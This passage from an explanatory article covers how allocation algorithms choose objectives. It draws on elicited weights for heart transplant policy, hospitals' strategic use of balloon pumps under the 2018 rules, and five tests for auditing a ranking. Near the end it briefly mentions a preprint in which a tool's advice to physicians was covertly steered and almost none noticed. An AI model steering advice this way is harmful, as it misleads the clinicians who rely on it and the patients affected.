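With six objectives, the program asks up to 30 questions to narrow the range of possible weights in this way. If the range is still too wide, it starts from a list of millions of candidates, asks the participant to rank small samples, and discards every candidate that the answers rule out. The first method is fast in practice but can stall, while the second has a mathematical limit on the expected number of questions. Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40.

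The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting score. To do this, they calculated the best allocation for January to March 2019 with full knowledge of what would happen, then trained a neural network to imitate it without that knowledge. The table shows simulated monthly averages for April to December. "Most life years" is a policy that always gives the heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain.

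| Objective | Average weight | Current US policy | Most life years | Elicited values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year after listing | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who receive a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for patients from distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
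| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Combined score | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 |

The new policy reached 95% of the score that perfect foresight would allow, compared with 66% for the current policy, and did better on every measure except distance. But maximising life years alone, without eliciting any weights, would have achieved more than nine-tenths of the improvement in the combined score. The elicited weights mainly changed who benefited. Compared with the life-years policy, the new policy produced 0.11 fewer life years per donor but raised the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for patients from distressed communities and by 3.3 points for those who are hard to match.

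Participants cared a lot about survival on the waiting list, but this had almost no effect on the comparison because none of the policies could change survival much. Even perfect foresight raised it only to 87.6%.

The weights came from 26 people in academic communities. The researchers note that this is comparable to the number of large American transplant centres, but that doesn't make the participants representative of surgeons, let alone patients or donors' families. The researchers also excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so the results cover only those who completed all 40 comparisons of six numbers each.

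An average can hide disagreement among participants. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a minority must have cared about these patients far more than the rest. Averaging the weights maximises the sum of the participants' utilities, which applies the principle of greatest total benefit to opinions. The researchers say other ways of combining the weights are possible.

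Fixed weights also can't express a guaranteed minimum. A participant might insist that at least half of disadvantaged patients receive a heart but care little about any increase beyond that, and no single weight describes this view. Zilberstein and colleagues use fixed weights for a practical reason. They prove that if people's values could take any form in which improving on one objective never makes the overall outcome worse, finding the best outcome could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

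To check whether fixed weights were good enough, the researchers asked each participant ten more questions. The weights predicted 80% of the answers that expressed a preference, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the wrong predictions involved pairs that the weights rated nearly equal. Language models that also read participants' written explanations did no better, but only 13 people had given explanations. For those people, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers and the best language model predicted 79.2%, a difference of about four answers out of 130.

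Asking about results seems clearly better than asking about blood type and distance. Still, some people also care how a system chooses, and might object to ranking patients by neighbourhood even if the totals improved. A question about totals can't capture that objection or account for anything outside the six objectives, such as quality of life. Another advantage of a points system over a neural network is that a patient can look up the points and see why someone else came first.

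### Hospitals change their behaviour

The simulation replays events from 2019, so it presumably leaves out how hospitals react to a new policy. A companion paper, *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026), describes what happened after the United States changed its heart allocation rules in 2018.

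The new rules sorted patients into six levels of urgency, partly according to the device keeping them alive. Patients with a balloon pump, which sits in the main artery and supports a weak heart, went to the second-highest level, while those with a longer-lasting implanted pump went to the fourth. The share of transplant recipients who had been on a balloon pump then rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Some doctors may have had good medical reasons for choosing the balloon pump, but the choice also gave their patients higher priority. Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce blood flow to other organs, so patients may have taken on extra risk to move up the list.

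The rules also favour people who have waited longer, which gives hospitals a reason to list patients early. This puts patients who decline quickly at a disadvantage. Among the most urgent candidates who died on the list between 2010 and 2024, nearly 14% died within a week, before they could build up much waiting time.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend measuring urgency by facts that are harder to manipulate, and auditing a random sample of cases, with penalties for devices that doctors can't justify. If auditors check one case in twenty and always recognise an unjustified pump, the penalty must be more than 20 times the hospital's gain to deter misuse. A penalty that large could also discourage doctors from using the pump when a patient needs it, and the researchers warn that badly designed audits can backfire.

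### Five tests for an objective

An organisation can test a ranking without first settling which principle is right. It should begin by naming the true goal. Neely suggests that executives should be able to state the objective, who chose it, which trade-offs they accepted and when they will review it. This is an adviser's opinion, but the case of the spending algorithm supports it, because researchers found the bias only when they checked the algorithm against health. Writing the goal down can't show that it is too narrow. If a hospital's written goal is "as many years of life as possible", leaving out U will look like a success.

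The next step is to compare the proxy with the goal in each subgroup. Analysts take people with similar scores and check whether some groups are worse off by a second measure. Obermeyer and colleagues did this with blood tests and blood pressure, which makes this the best-supported of the five tests. The test can't find a subgroup that nobody has recorded, such as patients with a collapsed lung but no chest drain. It also fails if the second measure has the same bias as the first, as a count of diagnoses may.

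Someone should then list the highest-need cases below the cut-off and read, say, the top fifty records. Reading can reveal patterns that no database column records; a radiologist first noticed the drains while looking through missed cases. Scarcity alone will put needy people on the list, so the reader should compare them with the fifty least needy people who got a place. If the two groups look alike, the problem is probably a shortage of places. This test misses anyone whose need never entered the records, including the patient whose sepsis no doctor suspected.

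Rerunning the ranking with a second objective shows who gains and loses from the choice. Retraining the spending algorithm to predict illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-ranked patients, and the heart simulation shows who would benefit if life years were not the only aim. But a rerun can't reveal a person whom both objectives leave out. In the clinic example, all four objectives left out patient F, so switching between them would not have revealed the omission. A rerun on old records also misses changes in behaviour, such as the rise in balloon pump use.

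The last test is to audit appeals and overrides by checking who asks for an exception, who gets one and what happens afterwards. American organ agencies may skip the waiting list when an organ is at risk of spoiling. For kidneys, they did so in 2% of allocations in 2020 and 18% in 2023. Anagnostides and colleagues cite evidence that the exceptions tended to favour wealthier patients. The number of discarded organs also rose over the same period, which casts doubt on the claim that the exceptions were saving organs. After federal officials began to examine the practice in 2025, the rate across all organs fell from 20% in 2024 to 9% by early 2026. This fall is good evidence that scrutiny changes behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the agencies also stopped making exceptions that would have saved an organ.

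Records of appeals and overrides contain only the decisions that somebody challenged. Patients did not appeal most nursing-facility denials, and almost none of the physicians in the preprint noticed that the advice had been steered. An auditor who looked only at overrides could therefore find very few overrides in the cases where the advice did the most harm. To find those cases, reviewers need a random sample of unchallenged decisions, and they should judge each case before they see what the tool recommended.
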